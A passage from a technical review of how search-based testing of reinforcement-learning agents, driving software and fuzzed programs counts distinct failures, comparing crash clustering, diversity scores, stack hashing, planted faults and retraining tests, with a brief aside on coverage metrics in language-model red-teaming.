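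To measure diversity, Kang and colleagues clustered the crashes using the procedure from *The Pursuit of Diversity*. They grouped the scenarios into input clusters and the trajectories into output clusters. The numbers below are averages over the five repeats. QDFuzz is the quality-diversity method of Mazouni and colleagues.

| Method | BipedalWalker crashes | Input clusters | Output clusters | CARLA crashes | Input clusters | Output clusters |
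|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 291 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 8,026 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 157 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 140 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 77 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

On BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz found 63% more unique crashes than QDFuzz but fewer output clusters, with about 920 crashes per cluster compared with about 450 for QDFuzz. In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes of any method and the fewest output clusters. SeqDivFuzz found the fewest crashes but the second most output clusters.

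On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz led random testing by only 0.6 clusters, while each method's results varied by about two clusters between repeats. Across the three environments, Kang and colleagues found no significant difference in output diversity between the two methods. Mazouni and colleagues had likewise found that no method significantly beat random testing on failing cells in BipedalWalker.

The ranking can also depend on whether the methods get equal time or an equal number of runs. In 12 hours on BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz completed about 359,000 runs and QDFuzz about 132,000. MDPFuzz found more unique crashes in total, but 5.6% of QDFuzz's runs produced one, compared with 3.3% of MDPFuzz's. If these rates held, QDFuzz would find more in an equal number of runs. Equal time is fairer for a tester with a deadline, while equal runs may suit one whose simulator is so slow that the search method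 adds little to the total time.

### Varied scenarios and varied behaviour

On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz had the most input clusters but tied for the fewest output clusters, while QDFuzz had only two input clusters but the most output clusters. In CARLA, G-Model also had only two input clusters but the most output clusters. A tester who measured only the scenarios (inputs) would therefore have chosen a different method from one who measured only the trajectories (outputs).

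Kang and colleagues write in one passage that SeqDivFuzz has the highest output diversity on BipedalWalker, at 8 clusters, but their table lists the 8 under input diversity and gives 2 for output. The mistake weakens the broader conclusion that SeqDivFuzz excels at finding varied crash behaviour, because on BipedalWalker its varied scenarios did not produce varied crashes, at least by this clustering.

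Claims about diversity are hard to interpret unless they specify what varied. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin (2026) reports that the method produced more diverse test cases than random testing and found a first failure with less than half the effort. Diverse test cases don't on their own show that the failures were varied.

*DiCriTest* (2025) measures the coverage of scenarios, the distance between their starting conditions, and the similarity of trajectories. Across five environments, its method's coverage of critical scenarios was between 23% and 379% higher than MDPFuzz's. The method led on most, but not all, of the diversity comparisons. Reporting measures of both scenarios and trajectories shows whether a method produces new behaviour or only new starting conditions.

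### Different seeds, perhaps the same problem

Kang and colleagues also compared the initial seeds that led to crashes and found almost no overlap between methods. They conclude that the methods explore different regions and uncover distinct crash behaviour, so testers should combine several of them.

The first part of this conclusion is well supported, but the second doesn't follow from the seeds alone. A robot that loses its balance on steps could do so on many different courses, so two fuzzers could expose that defect without sharing any seeds. Each fuzzer also selects seeds by its own rules, which partly explains the lack of overlap.

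Another of their experiments suggests that the crashes found by different methods have something in common. They trained classifiers to recognise an approaching crash on BipedalWalker from 25 steps of observations and actions. Classifiers trained on one method's crashes and tested on another's were 93% to 100% accurate. Since 30% of the examples were crashes, a classifier that always predicted safety would have scored about 70%.

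This doesn't prove that the crashes share a cause either, because the classifiers used the last 25 steps before each crash. A robot that is already falling probably looks much the same whether it tripped on a step or misjudged a pit. The seeds exaggerate the differences between crashes and the final steps may hide them, so we can't tell from either how many defects the methods found.

Kang and colleagues looked more directly at causes in a small check on BipedalWalker, using heatmaps of how much each part of the robot's input contributed to its decisions at each step. In two crashes from one cluster, the robot was unstable at low speed and fell forwards, while in two from another, it failed to recover its support and fell backwards. They take this as evidence that clusters reflect root causes "to some degree".

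The check covered only four crashes, out of thousands, from two clusters. It gives some reason to think that those two clusters deserve separate attention. But the search would over-count failures if two clusters had the same cause, and detecting this would require comparing many pairs of clusters. The direction of a fall is also an outcome, so a single weakness in balance could produce both kinds of fall.

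### When a second defect lowers the cluster count

Many of the cluster counts in the study by Kang and colleagues are suspiciously regular. Of the 36 averages in their table, 20 are exactly 2 with no variation between repeats, and none is below 2. In MountainCar, every method had two output clusters, although the number of crashes ranged from about 1,000 to 5,900.

The silhouette score cannot evaluate a single cluster, so their procedure may be unable to return fewer than two. A result of two could then mean one kind of crash, two kinds, or several that the rule requiring a 20% improvement did not separate.

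The lack of any lower value also suggests that they clustered each method's crashes separately. If so, the counts can be misleading in another way, because finding a new kind of failure can reduce the number of clusters.

Suppose, for example, that one search finds only the warehouse robot's 30 late-braking crashes. Their impact speeds form six bunches because the robot carries six different loads. Two clusters give a silhouette of 0.63 and six give 0.78, which is 23% higher, so the rule selects six. A second search finds those 30 crashes and the ten low-obstacle crashes, the same 40 failures as in the earlier clustering example, where the rule selected two clusters.

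| | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 30 | 40 |
| Defects | 1 | 2 |
| Clusters under the 20% rule | 6 | 2 |

The second search found everything the first did, plus another defect, but its cluster count is only a third as high. The low-obstacle crashes are so far from the others that the gaps between loads affect the silhouette score less.

Testers can prevent this by pooling both searches' failures, clustering them once, and counting how many of the clusters each search reached. Adding failures to one search's list could then never lower its score.

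### Reaching many clusters or spreading evenly

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) used shared clusters to compare methods for testing driving software. Their method, also called SimFusion, switches between a fast, simple simulator and a slow, realistic one. It uses the slow one when a classifier predicts that the two would probably disagree on a scenario's outcome. They compared it with searches that used only one simulator, and with a surrogate-assisted search that sometimes replaced the slow simulator with a model's prediction.

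In one experiment, researchers used four search methods to find failures in an AI driving agent. They described each failure by features such as the smallest distance to another road user and the car's hardest braking, then clustered the failures from all four methods together. They scored each method by cluster coverage, the share of clusters it reached, and by entropy, which measures how evenly its failures were spread across clusters. In the scenario where a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, the best and worst methods by coverage were different from the best and worst by entropy.

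| Method | Average failures per search | Cluster coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 17 | 23% | 64% |
| Slow simulator only | 76 | 60% | 80% |
| Surrogate-assisted | 164 | 11% | 91% |
| SimFusion | 247 | 94% | 43% |

SimFusion ranked first by coverage and last by entropy, and the surrogate-assisted search did the opposite. The slow simulator alone beat the fast one on both measures.

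A search can have low coverage and high entropy if it reaches few clusters but divides its failures evenly among them. The entropy scores seem to be relative to the clusters that each method reached, because a method that reached only 11% of all the clusters could not plausibly score 91% relative to all of them. On that basis, a search that reached just two clusters and split its failures two to one would score about 92%.

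Coverage ignores how common each kind of failure is. Like the Hill number that does the same, it is the more useful measure for planning repairs.

SimFusion's coverage in this scenario is harder to interpret because SimFusion produced about half of the failures. This gave it more chances to reach each cluster and more influence on where the clusters formed, since the clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, forms clusters where failures are dense. In the other two scenarios, SimFusion led on both measures, so its advantage there depends less on which one is used.

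### Disagreement on language-model prompts

Measures also rank search methods differently when the tests are prompts for language models. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts into 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 risk categories and 11 styles. On one model, one method filled 83% of the cells and had a QD-score of 66.3, while another filled 75% but had a QD-score of 77.0 because the prompts in its filled cells scored higher.

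Wang and colleagues also argue that distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompts' meaning, is a poor measure of variety. Two prompts can have distant embeddings and still belong to the same category and style.

Their own method had the highest coverage and QD-score on all three models in the main comparison, but it had an advantage because its training rewarded prompts that matched specified cells of the same grid. To check whether the result depended on the language model that labelled the styles, they had a different model relabel them. QD-scores fell by 2% to 14%, but their method stayed ahead of the two rivals they rechecked. The ranking was therefore more stable than the scores, although both models chose labels from the same list of styles.

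### What a comparison of searches can establish

If two searches have the same budget and are scored with the same measure, testers can tell which reached more cells or clusters. But the ranking may depend on how finely the measure divides the failures. Xu and colleagues warn that, for this reason, reporting cluster coverage for only one number of clusters can bias a comparison.

Suppose search A finds all 30 of the warehouse robot's late-braking crashes. Search B finds the ten low-obstacle crashes and five of the late-braking ones, all with the same load. The testers pool the crashes and cluster them by impact speed.

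| Shared clusters | Reached by A | Reached by B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (one per defect) | 1 | 2 |
| 7 (one per load, plus low obstacles) | 6 | 2 |
| 8 (one per bunch of speeds) | 6 | 3 |

Search B found both defects, but it ranks first only when the failures are grouped into two clusters. Reporting results for several numbers of clusters would show that the ranking depends on this choice, but the testers still wouldn't know which result to believe.

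They should also separate the variety of failures from their number. Suppose one search finds 40 failures in 24 cells, distributed as in the earlier examples, and another finds 20 failures in 17 cells. A random sample of 20 failures from the first search would cover about 15 cells on average. So the first search covers more cells in total, but the second finds slightly more variety for the same number of failures. A developer who has time to inspect only 20 failures might prefer the second.

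Even with these adjustments, a ranking of searches does not show how many defects each one found. If one search reaches seven clusters and another reaches five, both may have found the same single defect, or the second may have found more defects than the first. The researchers did not know how many defects their agents had, so they could not check whether the search with the most cells or clusters had also found the most defects.

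## Tests against systems whose bugs are known

Developers of ordinary software can often learn how many bugs caused a set of crashes by repairing the program and seeing which crashes stop. Researchers have used such repairs to check the rules by which fuzzers count distinct crashes. They can partly do the same with driving software, because much of it is code with settings that an engineer can change. A trained policy has no line of code to repair, so researchers need another way to find out how many defects it has.

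### How a fuzzer decides that a crash is new

Fuzzers save so many crashing inputs that they need an automatic rule for discarding repeats. One common rule uses the coverage profile, which records the jumps a run makes between blocks of code. The fuzzer AFL counts a crash as unique if the run makes a jump that no earlier crash made, or misses a jump that every earlier crash made. Counting failing cells in an archive is similar, because both methods treat a failure as new if the run went somewhere new, whatever caused the failure.

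A small program in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* shows how this rule can over-count. The program checks whether its input starts with "a", then calls the same faulty function either way. The two branches involve different jumps, so AFL counts two unique crashes although there is only one bug.

Stack hashing leaves out most of the route. At the moment of a crash, the call stack lists the functions that have started but not finished. The tool takes the most recent few, often three to five, converts them into a short code called a hash, and treats crashes with the same hash as duplicates. The count depends on how many functions the tool compares, as the earlier example of the faulty formatting function showed.

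*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* reviews 32 fuzzing papers from 2012 to 2018, of which seven used coverage profiles and seven used stack hashes.

### Nine bugs behind 57,000 crashes

The same paper measured how wrong these rules can be on cxxfilt, a small utility that makes the encoded function names in compiled programs readable. Developers had already fixed most of the bugs in later versions, so the researchers could use the fixes as an answer key:

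1. They ran AFL and its rival AFLFast repeatedly for 24 hours at a time, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's rule counted as unique.
2. They built 812 versions of the program, one for each change to its source files.
3. They ran every input on every version to find the change that stopped it from crashing. Inputs that stopped crashing after the same change had the same bug.
4. They added automatic checks for memory errors to each version, so that a change that merely hid an error would not look like a fix.
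5. They read each fixing change to see whether it repaired several bugs at once. One did, and they split it into five.

The remaining nine bugs accounted for 57,044 of the supposedly unique inputs, which the paper reports as an inflation of 6,339 times. Stack hashing with three functions did much better, but it still produced 595 hashes, or 66 per bug.

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes shared with other crashes |
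|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 14 |
| A | 228 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 106 | 24 | 3 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The paper's totals are slightly higher than the sums of these columns because they include a few inputs that stopped crashing for reasons the researchers could not explain.

About 16% of the hashes also matched crashes with a different cause. A tool that keeps one crash per hash could therefore discard the only evidence of a bug, even when its count is 66 times too high. Bug G caused only two crashes, and both shared hashes with other bugs' crashes, so the tool might have discarded both. In five cases, a run found a bug through just one crash, which also shared its hash with another bug's crash.

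Three of the nine bugs, B, D and E, caused 98% of the crashes. Every run found those three, but no run found all of the other six. Runs with more crashes did not reliably find more bugs. A developer who opened 20 crashes at random from the whole collection would have about a one in three chance of seeing any of the six rarer bugs.

Diversity scores would not have solved this problem. Even with a similarity function based on the true bug behind every crash, the Vendi score for this collection would be about 3.0 and the Kish number about 2.6, because both give little weight to rare groups.

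These figures come from one program, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some distinctions between bugs or mistaken an accidental change for a fix. Such errors would hardly matter compared with an inflation of several thousand times.

### Grouping methods that come closer

One way to improve on both rules is to run code that tests whether crashes share a cause. In *FuzzerAid*, Joshy and Le (2022) cut the program down to the statements needed to reproduce one crash. They then ran the other crashing inputs on this reduced program and grouped the inputs that produced the same failure with the original crash. If an input did not, they made another reduced program from it. Finally, they merged groups whose reduced programs were very similar.

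The paper tested the method on 3,020 crashes from 15 bugs, using developers' patches to identify which bug caused each crash. The method produced 17 groups, plus two that the paper counts separately. The next best method produced 40 groups, and others produced from 100 to more than 1,000.

Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2026), in *GPTrace*, used a language model to compare crashes. They converted each crash's call stack and memory-error report into embeddings, added these together, and clustered the results with HDBSCAN. Their test covered more than 300,000 crashes from 50 known bugs in 14 programs. They compared GPTrace with three other tools:

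- Crashwalk hashes the call stack.
- DeFault compares the blocks of code most closely associated with crashing.
- Igor looks for a shorter route to each crash and then compares the routes.

As with the image clusters, purity falls when a method merges bugs. Inverse purity is the share of crashes that are in the cluster holding the most crashes from their bug, so it falls when a method splits bugs. The F-measure combines the two. The cluster counts below are totals for the 14 programs, and the percentages are averages.

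| Method | Clusters for 50 bugs | Purity | Inverse purity | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTrace | 75 | 98% | 94% | 94% |
| Crashwalk | 1,213 | 98% | 69% | 76% |
| DeFault | 28 | 82% | 97% | 82% |
| Igor | 40 | 78% | 83% | 72% |

Igor's total is the closest to 50, but its groups are the worst by F-measure. It merged some bugs and split others, and these errors partly cancelled out in the total. GPTrace had a milder version of this problem on one image-conversion program. It found six clusters for six bugs, but about 15% of the crashes were in a cluster where another bug was more common. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified the right bugs.

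The program xmllint, which had eight bugs, was the hardest case. Crashwalk produced 825 groups, GPTrace 22 and DeFault one. DeFault therefore didn't separate any of the bugs, but its F-measure was 75%, compared with 68% for GPTrace. One bug caused about 79% of the crashes, and the F-measure weights every crash equally, so putting all the crashes in one group lowered the score only slightly. A score that weights each bug equally would be more useful to developers who need to fix all eight.

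GPTrace's result on xmllint was also fragile. When Herter and colleagues left out the memory-error reports, or replaced the language model with either of two others, the 22 clusters merged into one. On a program with three bugs, leaving out a shortened version of the call stack raised the number of clusters from 5 to 36. The average scores barely changed in most of these tests, so a pipeline that performs well on average can still be badly wrong about one program.

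Stack hashing inflates counts by such different amounts in different programs that a tester cannot correct a count by dividing it by a typical inflation. Among the programs with a single bug, Crashwalk produced one group for two of them, and 99 and 121 for two others. A similar correction for archive cells would need evidence that inflation varies much less between agents than between these programs.

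### One bug can distort the rest of the search

*FirmReBugger* uses a separate check, written by its developers, for each known bug instead of grouping crashes by similarity. Each check inspects the simulated device's memory and processor while an input runs again. It reports whether the input reached the faulty code, whether it triggered the bug, and whether the device crashed. The check can therefore identify a bug even if it crashes the device in many places or doesn't crash it at all.

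The team typically needed between 30 minutes and four hours to find a bug's root cause, and about another 30 minutes to write an accurate check for it. They wrote 313 checks for 187 bugs, some of which appear in more than one version of a program.

Their examples show why simpler rules fail on this kind of software. Hardware signals can interrupt a program at any moment, so the same bug may crash it with different functions on the call stack. In another program, two bugs write past the ends of neighbouring blocks of memory, and both can damage the same value. The program then crashes at the same place, so a rule based on crash location counts them as one.

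A common bug can also hide a rare one. In a door lock's software, one easily triggered bug caused about 1,600 crashes. The researchers who first analysed them reported two bugs, and the FirmReBugger team later found a third. Evaluations of five other fuzzers had covered the same program without reporting it. The team believes the third bug was missed because there were so many crashes, but it did not test this.

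A bug can inflate the measure of how much a search has explored. A fuzzer appeared to reach a large share of a thermostat's code, but more than 35% of the measured coverage came from one bug. The bug let the fuzzer's inputs overwrite the addresses that determine which code runs next, so execution jumped to places that normal operation could not reach. An agent's archive could have the same problem. A walking robot that loses its balance may tumble in many unusual ways, so a single weakness could fill cells that the robot would never reach while walking.

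### Finding causes in driving software

A conventional driving system has separate modules that perceive the surroundings, predict what other road users will do, plan a route and control the car. Engineers can change each module's settings and run an accident again. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, turned this into a method with four steps:

1. Replay the accident in a simulator.
2. Keep the software fixed and look for the smallest change to the scene that prevents the accident, such as removing a truck or changing its speed. This identifies the object that triggered it.
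3. Compare the messages that the modules exchange in the accident and in the safe run, and find the module where they first diverge.
4. Restore the original scene and look for the smallest change to that module's settings that prevents the accident without greatly altering the car's path beforehand.

In one example, a car stopped suddenly in the middle of a roundabout because its vision system had partly mistaken a red truck ahead for a red light. Removing the truck prevented the stop. The car was set to brake whenever its estimate of the need to brake exceeded 0.1, and the truck produced an estimate of about 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.5 let the car continue, but raising its speed limit made no difference.

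The third step matters because a system can have many settings. Baidu's Apollo, one of the two driving systems in the study, has 1,114. When Feng and colleagues searched the settings of all modules at once, they found no cause within 12 hours.

The researchers applied the method to 144 accidents from earlier studies, which they had sorted into 12 types by the car's behaviour, the traffic situation and the outcome. For ten of the types, they identified a setting that could prevent the accident. The other two involved missing features, such as a way to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side.

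Those ten types led to nine settings, because the braking threshold explained both the stop behind the red truck and a stop for a traffic light that applied to another road. If each setting counts as one cause, sorting accidents by what the car visibly did came much closer to the number of causes than counting accidents would have. But the results list only one setting per type, so they do not show whether all 43 accidents in the largest type had the same cause.

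The two sudden stops could also be counted as one defect or two. A threshold of 0.2 prevented the first, but preventing the second required 0.9. Setting the threshold to 0.9 would probably prevent both, but a car that brakes only when it is almost certain may run real red lights. If engineers rejected that fix and instead retrained the vision system separately on trucks and on misleading traffic lights, they would count two defects. The one-fix criterion gives a clear answer only after someone decides which fixes are acceptable.

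Feng and colleagues tested their changes on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and every changed setting improved the car's success rate. Because these runs were close to the original accidents, they may not have revealed harm in other situations. The researchers describe the method as a way to tune settings and leave the full repair to engineers.

Knowing how a failure was fixed does not always settle what caused it. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to investigate 12 past incidents with driverless mining trucks, all of which engineers had already fixed. In ten cases, one of the agents' three best explanations pointed to the file that engineers had changed. Two experts then compared the explanations with the known fixes. The first expert accepted at least one explanation in nine cases, and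 the second did so in four. Experts who disagree this much about whether an explanation matches a fix may also disagree about whether two failures share a cause.

These methods help least with the kind of agent this report is mainly about. Feng and colleagues state that when a driver is trained as a single network, including by reinforcement learning, their method can identify the object that triggered a failure but not a faulty module or setting. Developers would then have to retrain the driver instead of patching it.

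### New scenarios with a known cause

Testers can also start from one failure and create others with the same cause. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bug2Scenario* for Autoware, an open-source driving system. They gave a language model the record of a failure, and it described the chain of events that seemed to produce the failure. It then proposed changes to the weather, the route or the other road users that should leave this chain intact. Fixed rules turned each proposal into a scenario for the simulator.

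In the main comparison, six language models produced 180 new scenarios from 30 failures. The same models produced another 180 when given only a summary of the original scenario and a label such as "collision". Two doctoral students then used evidence including videos and logs to judge whether the original cause remained.

| Outcome | With a description of the cause | With only a summary and label |
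|---|---|---|
| Broke a driving rule | 94 | 87 |
| Clearly kept the cause | 65 | 53 |
| Partly kept the cause, or a borderline case | 34 | 27 |
| Did not keep the cause | 81 | 100 |

The first row overlaps with the others. Even with the fuller description, at least 29 of the 94 scenarios that broke a rule did not clearly break it for the original reason. In one case, the original failure was a collision with a road user in the car's path, but the scenario made from the label alone ended with the car running a red light.

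Describing the cause helped modestly. The difference in clearly preserved causes could have been due to chance (p = 0.10), and was statistically significant only when Cao and colleagues also counted partial and borderline cases (p = 0.01).

Scenarios like these could measure over-counting directly. Suppose the warehouse robot's testers create 50 variants of one late-braking crash, confirm that they all have the same cause, and find that they fill 15 cells of the grid. The testers would then know that a single defect can fill at least 15 cells. Further variants might fill more, so they could not use 15 as the upper limit per defect when calculating a minimum number of defects.

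The confirmation is the weak point because the students judged whether the same chain of events had occurred, and nobody repaired the software to see whether the failures stopped together. Two collisions after a blocked route could look alike on video even if the car detected the obstacle late in one scenario and planned badly in the other.

### Planted faults as an answer key

If nobody knows an agent's defects, researchers can add some. Software testers have long planted faults in programs to see whether their tests detect them, a practice known as mutation testing. In *muPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) applied it to reinforcement learning by introducing mistakes into training. One mistake ends training too early, and another changes the discount factor, which controls how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones.

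They checked whether a set of test scenarios detects a fault as follows:

1. Train ten normal agents and ten with the fault, using matching random seeds so that they form pairs.
2. Run both agents in each pair on the test scenarios and count their failures.
3. Use a statistical test to decide whether the faulty agent fails significantly more often. Leave out pairs in which the normal agent fails more.
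4. Count the fault as detected if the faulty agent does significantly worse in at least half of the remaining pairs.

They excluded faults that made no detectable difference even on the training scenarios, and faults so severe that the agent failed in more than 90% of the training scenarios that its normal partner handled.

Thomas and colleagues compared two sets of scenarios to see whether the planted faults could distinguish good tests from poor ones. The easy set contained random scenarios in which the normal agent had stayed comfortably in control. For the hard set, they trained a network to predict failures and chose the scenarios it rated most dangerous. On Lunar Lander, with one common training algorithm, the easy scenarios exposed the faulty agent in 8% of pairs on average and the hard ones in 73%. On a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, the figures with another algorithm were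 66% and 71%, so the faults barely separated the two sets.

Researchers could use the same approach to compare searches by how many planted faults they detect, then check whether the search with the most failing cells also detects the most faults. This would address the main gap in the search experiments, which is that the true number of defects was unknown.

The test would not show which fault caused each failure, because it compares failure rates and a normal agent also fails sometimes. An agent trained for too short a time may also fail in many unrelated ways. For example, a warehouse robot might brake late, miss low obstacles and turn too widely. If longer training removed all three problems, they would count as one defect under the one-fix criterion, but almost any clustering by behaviour would separate them.

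A more general objection is that planted faults may not resemble natural ones. *FirmReBugger* notes that researchers still debate this for ordinary software. Thomas and colleagues addressed the objection by basing their faults on mistakes developers had discussed on Stack Exchange and GitHub. They identified 48 types of fault, derived 15 ways of planting them, and implemented the eight that work across different tasks.

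This is good evidence that people make such mistakes when they set up training. But an agent can have serious weaknesses without any of these mistakes, for instance because low obstacles rarely appeared in its training. The experimenters also choose how severe a planted fault is. In this study, they chose the mildest version of each fault that met their conditions, which makes the tests demanding but gives little evidence of how severe natural faults are.

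Narrower planted faults might suit the counting problem better. The warehouse robot's developers could train one robot without low obstacles, another without heavy loads, and a third without either, then compare all three with a normally trained robot. If the robots crashed into low obstacles only when their training had excluded them, the cause would be fairly clear. Attaoui and colleagues used a related idea when they added known problems, such as poor lighting, to test images.

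Even this answer key would be incomplete, because every robot would also have faults that nobody planted. The developers would know that a measure had under-counted if it merged the two planted faults, but if it counted five faults, they could not tell whether it had over-counted or had found three unplanted ones.

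## Retraining on one group of failures to see which others disappear

Developers can apply the one-fix criterion directly by training the agent on one group of its failures and seeing which other groups disappear too. This helps them count the original agent's defects, whereas planted faults help them check a counting method. If practising with heavy loads also stops the warehouse robot's late-braking crashes with light loads, the two groups probably share a defect. If the low-obstacle crashes continue, they probably have another cause.

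### The test as a table

A careful version of the test has five steps:

1. Divide the recorded failures into groups and set some of each group aside.
2. Copy the agent once per group, and train each copy on the rest of that group's failures.
3. Train another copy as a control, either on ordinary scenarios or on failures picked at random.
4. Run every copy on the failures set aside from every group.
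5. Run every copy on scenarios that the original agent handled well, to find new failures.

Suppose the warehouse robot's testers split the late-braking crashes by load and get the results below. Each number is the share of the set-aside crashes that no longer happen.

| Extra training on | Late braking, heavy loads | Late braking, light loads | Low obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late braking, heavy loads | 90% | 80% | 25% |
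| Late braking, light loads | 45% | 90% | 25% |
| Low obstacles | 20% | 20% | 85% |
| Ordinary scenarios (control) | 20% | 20% | 25% |

A quarter of the low-obstacle crashes disappear after training on late braking, but ordinary training removes just as many. The drop is therefore not due to training on late braking in particular. Without this control, it might have suggested that the defects overlap slightly.

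Testers can express the overlap as a share of the improvement from training on the group itself, after subtracting the control from both. For heavy-load training, the share is (80 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20) ≈ 0.86 on light-load crashes and zero on low-obstacle crashes.

In the opposite direction, from light loads to heavy ones, the result is only 0.36. A robot that learns to brake early enough for heavy loads will also stop in time with light ones, but the reverse may not be true. The one-fix criterion requires only that one fix work for both groups, so a high value in one direction is enough to meet it.

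### The first check on image clusters

Aghababaeyan and colleagues used this kind of test to check whether their clusters of misclassified images corresponded to faults. Earlier teams had retrained networks on images from all their clusters and improved accuracy. That improvement suggested that the clusters were useful for repair, but not that each cluster had its own cause.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested two networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They retrained each network on its original training images plus 85% of one cluster of failures, then tested it on the other 15% and on the remaining clusters. They repeated this five times per cluster with different random splits. They used only the ten largest clusters for each network because many clusters were too small and retraining took a lot of computation.

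| Network | Clusters found | Average accuracy on the cluster used for retraining | Average accuracy on the other clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 187 | 66.64% | 27.74% |
| ResNet20 | 177 | 69% | 29.80% |

The original networks had misclassified every image in these clusters, so accuracy started at zero. (The 66.64% is the published average, but the ten results listed for that network average 64.64%.)

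Aghababaeyan and colleagues concluded that images in the same cluster tend to fail because of the same fault, and that images in different clusters tend to fail because of different faults. Accuracy also rose on the other clusters, and they suggested this was because fixing one fault can partly fix related ones.

### Why the averages leave the number of defects open

Accuracy on the other clusters hardly depended on which cluster the researchers retrained on. It ranged from 27.1% to 28.6% for the 12-layer network and from 28% to 31% for ResNet20. If shared defects caused the improvement, all ten clusters would have to overlap with the rest to almost the same degree, so a general effect of retraining is a simpler explanation.

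Such an effect is likely because the test starts from images that the network got wrong. Many of them are probably borderline cases, and any further training will change the answers to some of these. Since every answer was already wrong, a change can only help or make no difference. Any right answers that became wrong would be for images outside the clusters, which this test did not measure.

The training data may also have contributed to the measured improvement. The clusters included misclassified images from the original training set as well as the test set, and the researchers reused that training set for retraining. They may therefore have measured the improvement partly on images the network had just been trained on.

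Controls would separate these effects from shared defects. If retraining on randomly chosen failures also corrected 28% of the images in a typical cluster, the 28% would not be evidence of shared defects. Retraining on the original images alone would show how much improvement comes from more training itself.

The averages also obscure pairs of clusters that share a defect, which are the pairs that cause over-counting. Suppose the 12-layer network had about 62 defects, each spread over three of the 187 clusters. Retraining on one cluster would then fix the same defect in only two of the other 186. If accuracy rose to 67% on those two and 28% on the rest, the average would be 28.4%, within the range the researchers observed.

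The results could fit even 19 defects with about ten clusters each. If retraining on one cluster gave a repair rate of 67% for its nine related clusters and about 26% for the 177 unrelated ones, the average would be close to the published 27.74%. Without a control, we can't tell whether the general effect of retraining is 26% or 28%. The experiment gives good evidence that most pairs of clusters behave differently, but it can't establish that the network has 187 defects, or even half as many. The full table, showing how much retraining on each cluster repaired every other cluster, would be much more informative than its row averages.

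The improvement within each cluster is also weaker evidence of a common cause than it seems. Aghababaeyan and colleagues included the true and predicted classes when they formed the clusters, so images in a cluster tend to look similar and have the same correct answer. A network retrained on 85% of them should classify the rest more accurately even if the original mistakes had several causes.

### Repeats with other networks and data

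Two later teams repeated the test. Zhang and colleagues picked three random clusters from each of four datasets instead of relying on the largest clusters. In *GIST*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) studied whether testers can reuse inputs generated for one network on another. They grouped failures using features from the tested network, then retrained on the five largest clusters for each of six networks, with three random splits per cluster.

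| Study | Failures | Accuracy on the cluster used | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 67% | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Steering angles from road images | 87% | 19% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Android apps | 81% | 32% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Film reviews | 79% | 16% |
| Tambon and colleagues | Slightly altered photographs | 45% to 100% | 7% to 12% |
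| Tambon and colleagues | Computer-generated pictures | 33% to 94% | 6% to 11% |
| Tambon and colleagues | Film reviews with replaced words | 83% to 100% | 8% to 55% |

The first four rows are averages over clusters, with accuracy measured as the improvement after retraining. The last three rows give the range across clusters.

The gap between the cluster used for retraining and the rest therefore appears for several kinds of data. In the *GIST* image experiments, retraining corrected so few failures in other clusters that any general effect must have been small. This makes it more plausible that the clusters differ, although the results are again averages over all the other clusters.

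The results for altered film reviews are harder to explain. For the language model RoBERTa, retraining on one cluster corrected 8% of the failures outside that cluster, while retraining on another corrected 50%. A uniform effect of retraining would not produce such a large difference. The failures in the second cluster may come from the same defect as many others, or retraining on its reviews may have pushed the model towards one answer.

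Tambon and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation. Each review is either positive or negative, so flipping a wrong answer makes it right. If retraining simply makes the model answer "positive" more often, it will correct misreadings of positive reviews even if they had unrelated causes. It would also make the model misread negative reviews more often, so testing on reviews that the model previously got right would expose the problem.

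They also point out that they generated some failures in different clusters from the same starting inputs. Training on one altered version of a review could help with another altered version of the same review in a different cluster, which would make the two clusters seem more closely related than they are.

### Diversity scores against cluster counts

Once they had clusters that they treated as faults, Aghababaeyan and colleagues could ask whether more diverse test sets reveal more of them. Their main measure was geometric diversity. Each image becomes a list of features, which one can picture as an arrow, and the score is the squared volume of the shape that the arrows span:

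geometric diversity = det(V × Vᵀ)

Here V is the table of features, with one row per image, and Vᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. For two arrows of length 1 whose similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) is s, the score is 1 − s², which is 0.75 when s is 0.5 and 0.19 when s is 0.9. The score is zero whenever a set contains two identical images, so the researchers had to remove duplicates first.

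The researchers first checked the diversity score on sets of 100 images with one to ten classes, and it rose steadily as they added classes. They then drew 60 random test sets of each of several sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared each set's diversity with the number of fault clusters it reached. For four combinations of network and dataset, the rank correlations were between 0.25 and 0.39. Even at 0.39, diversity accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the rankings. Measures of how many of the network's neurons a test set activates did worse, and most of their correlations were not statistically significant.

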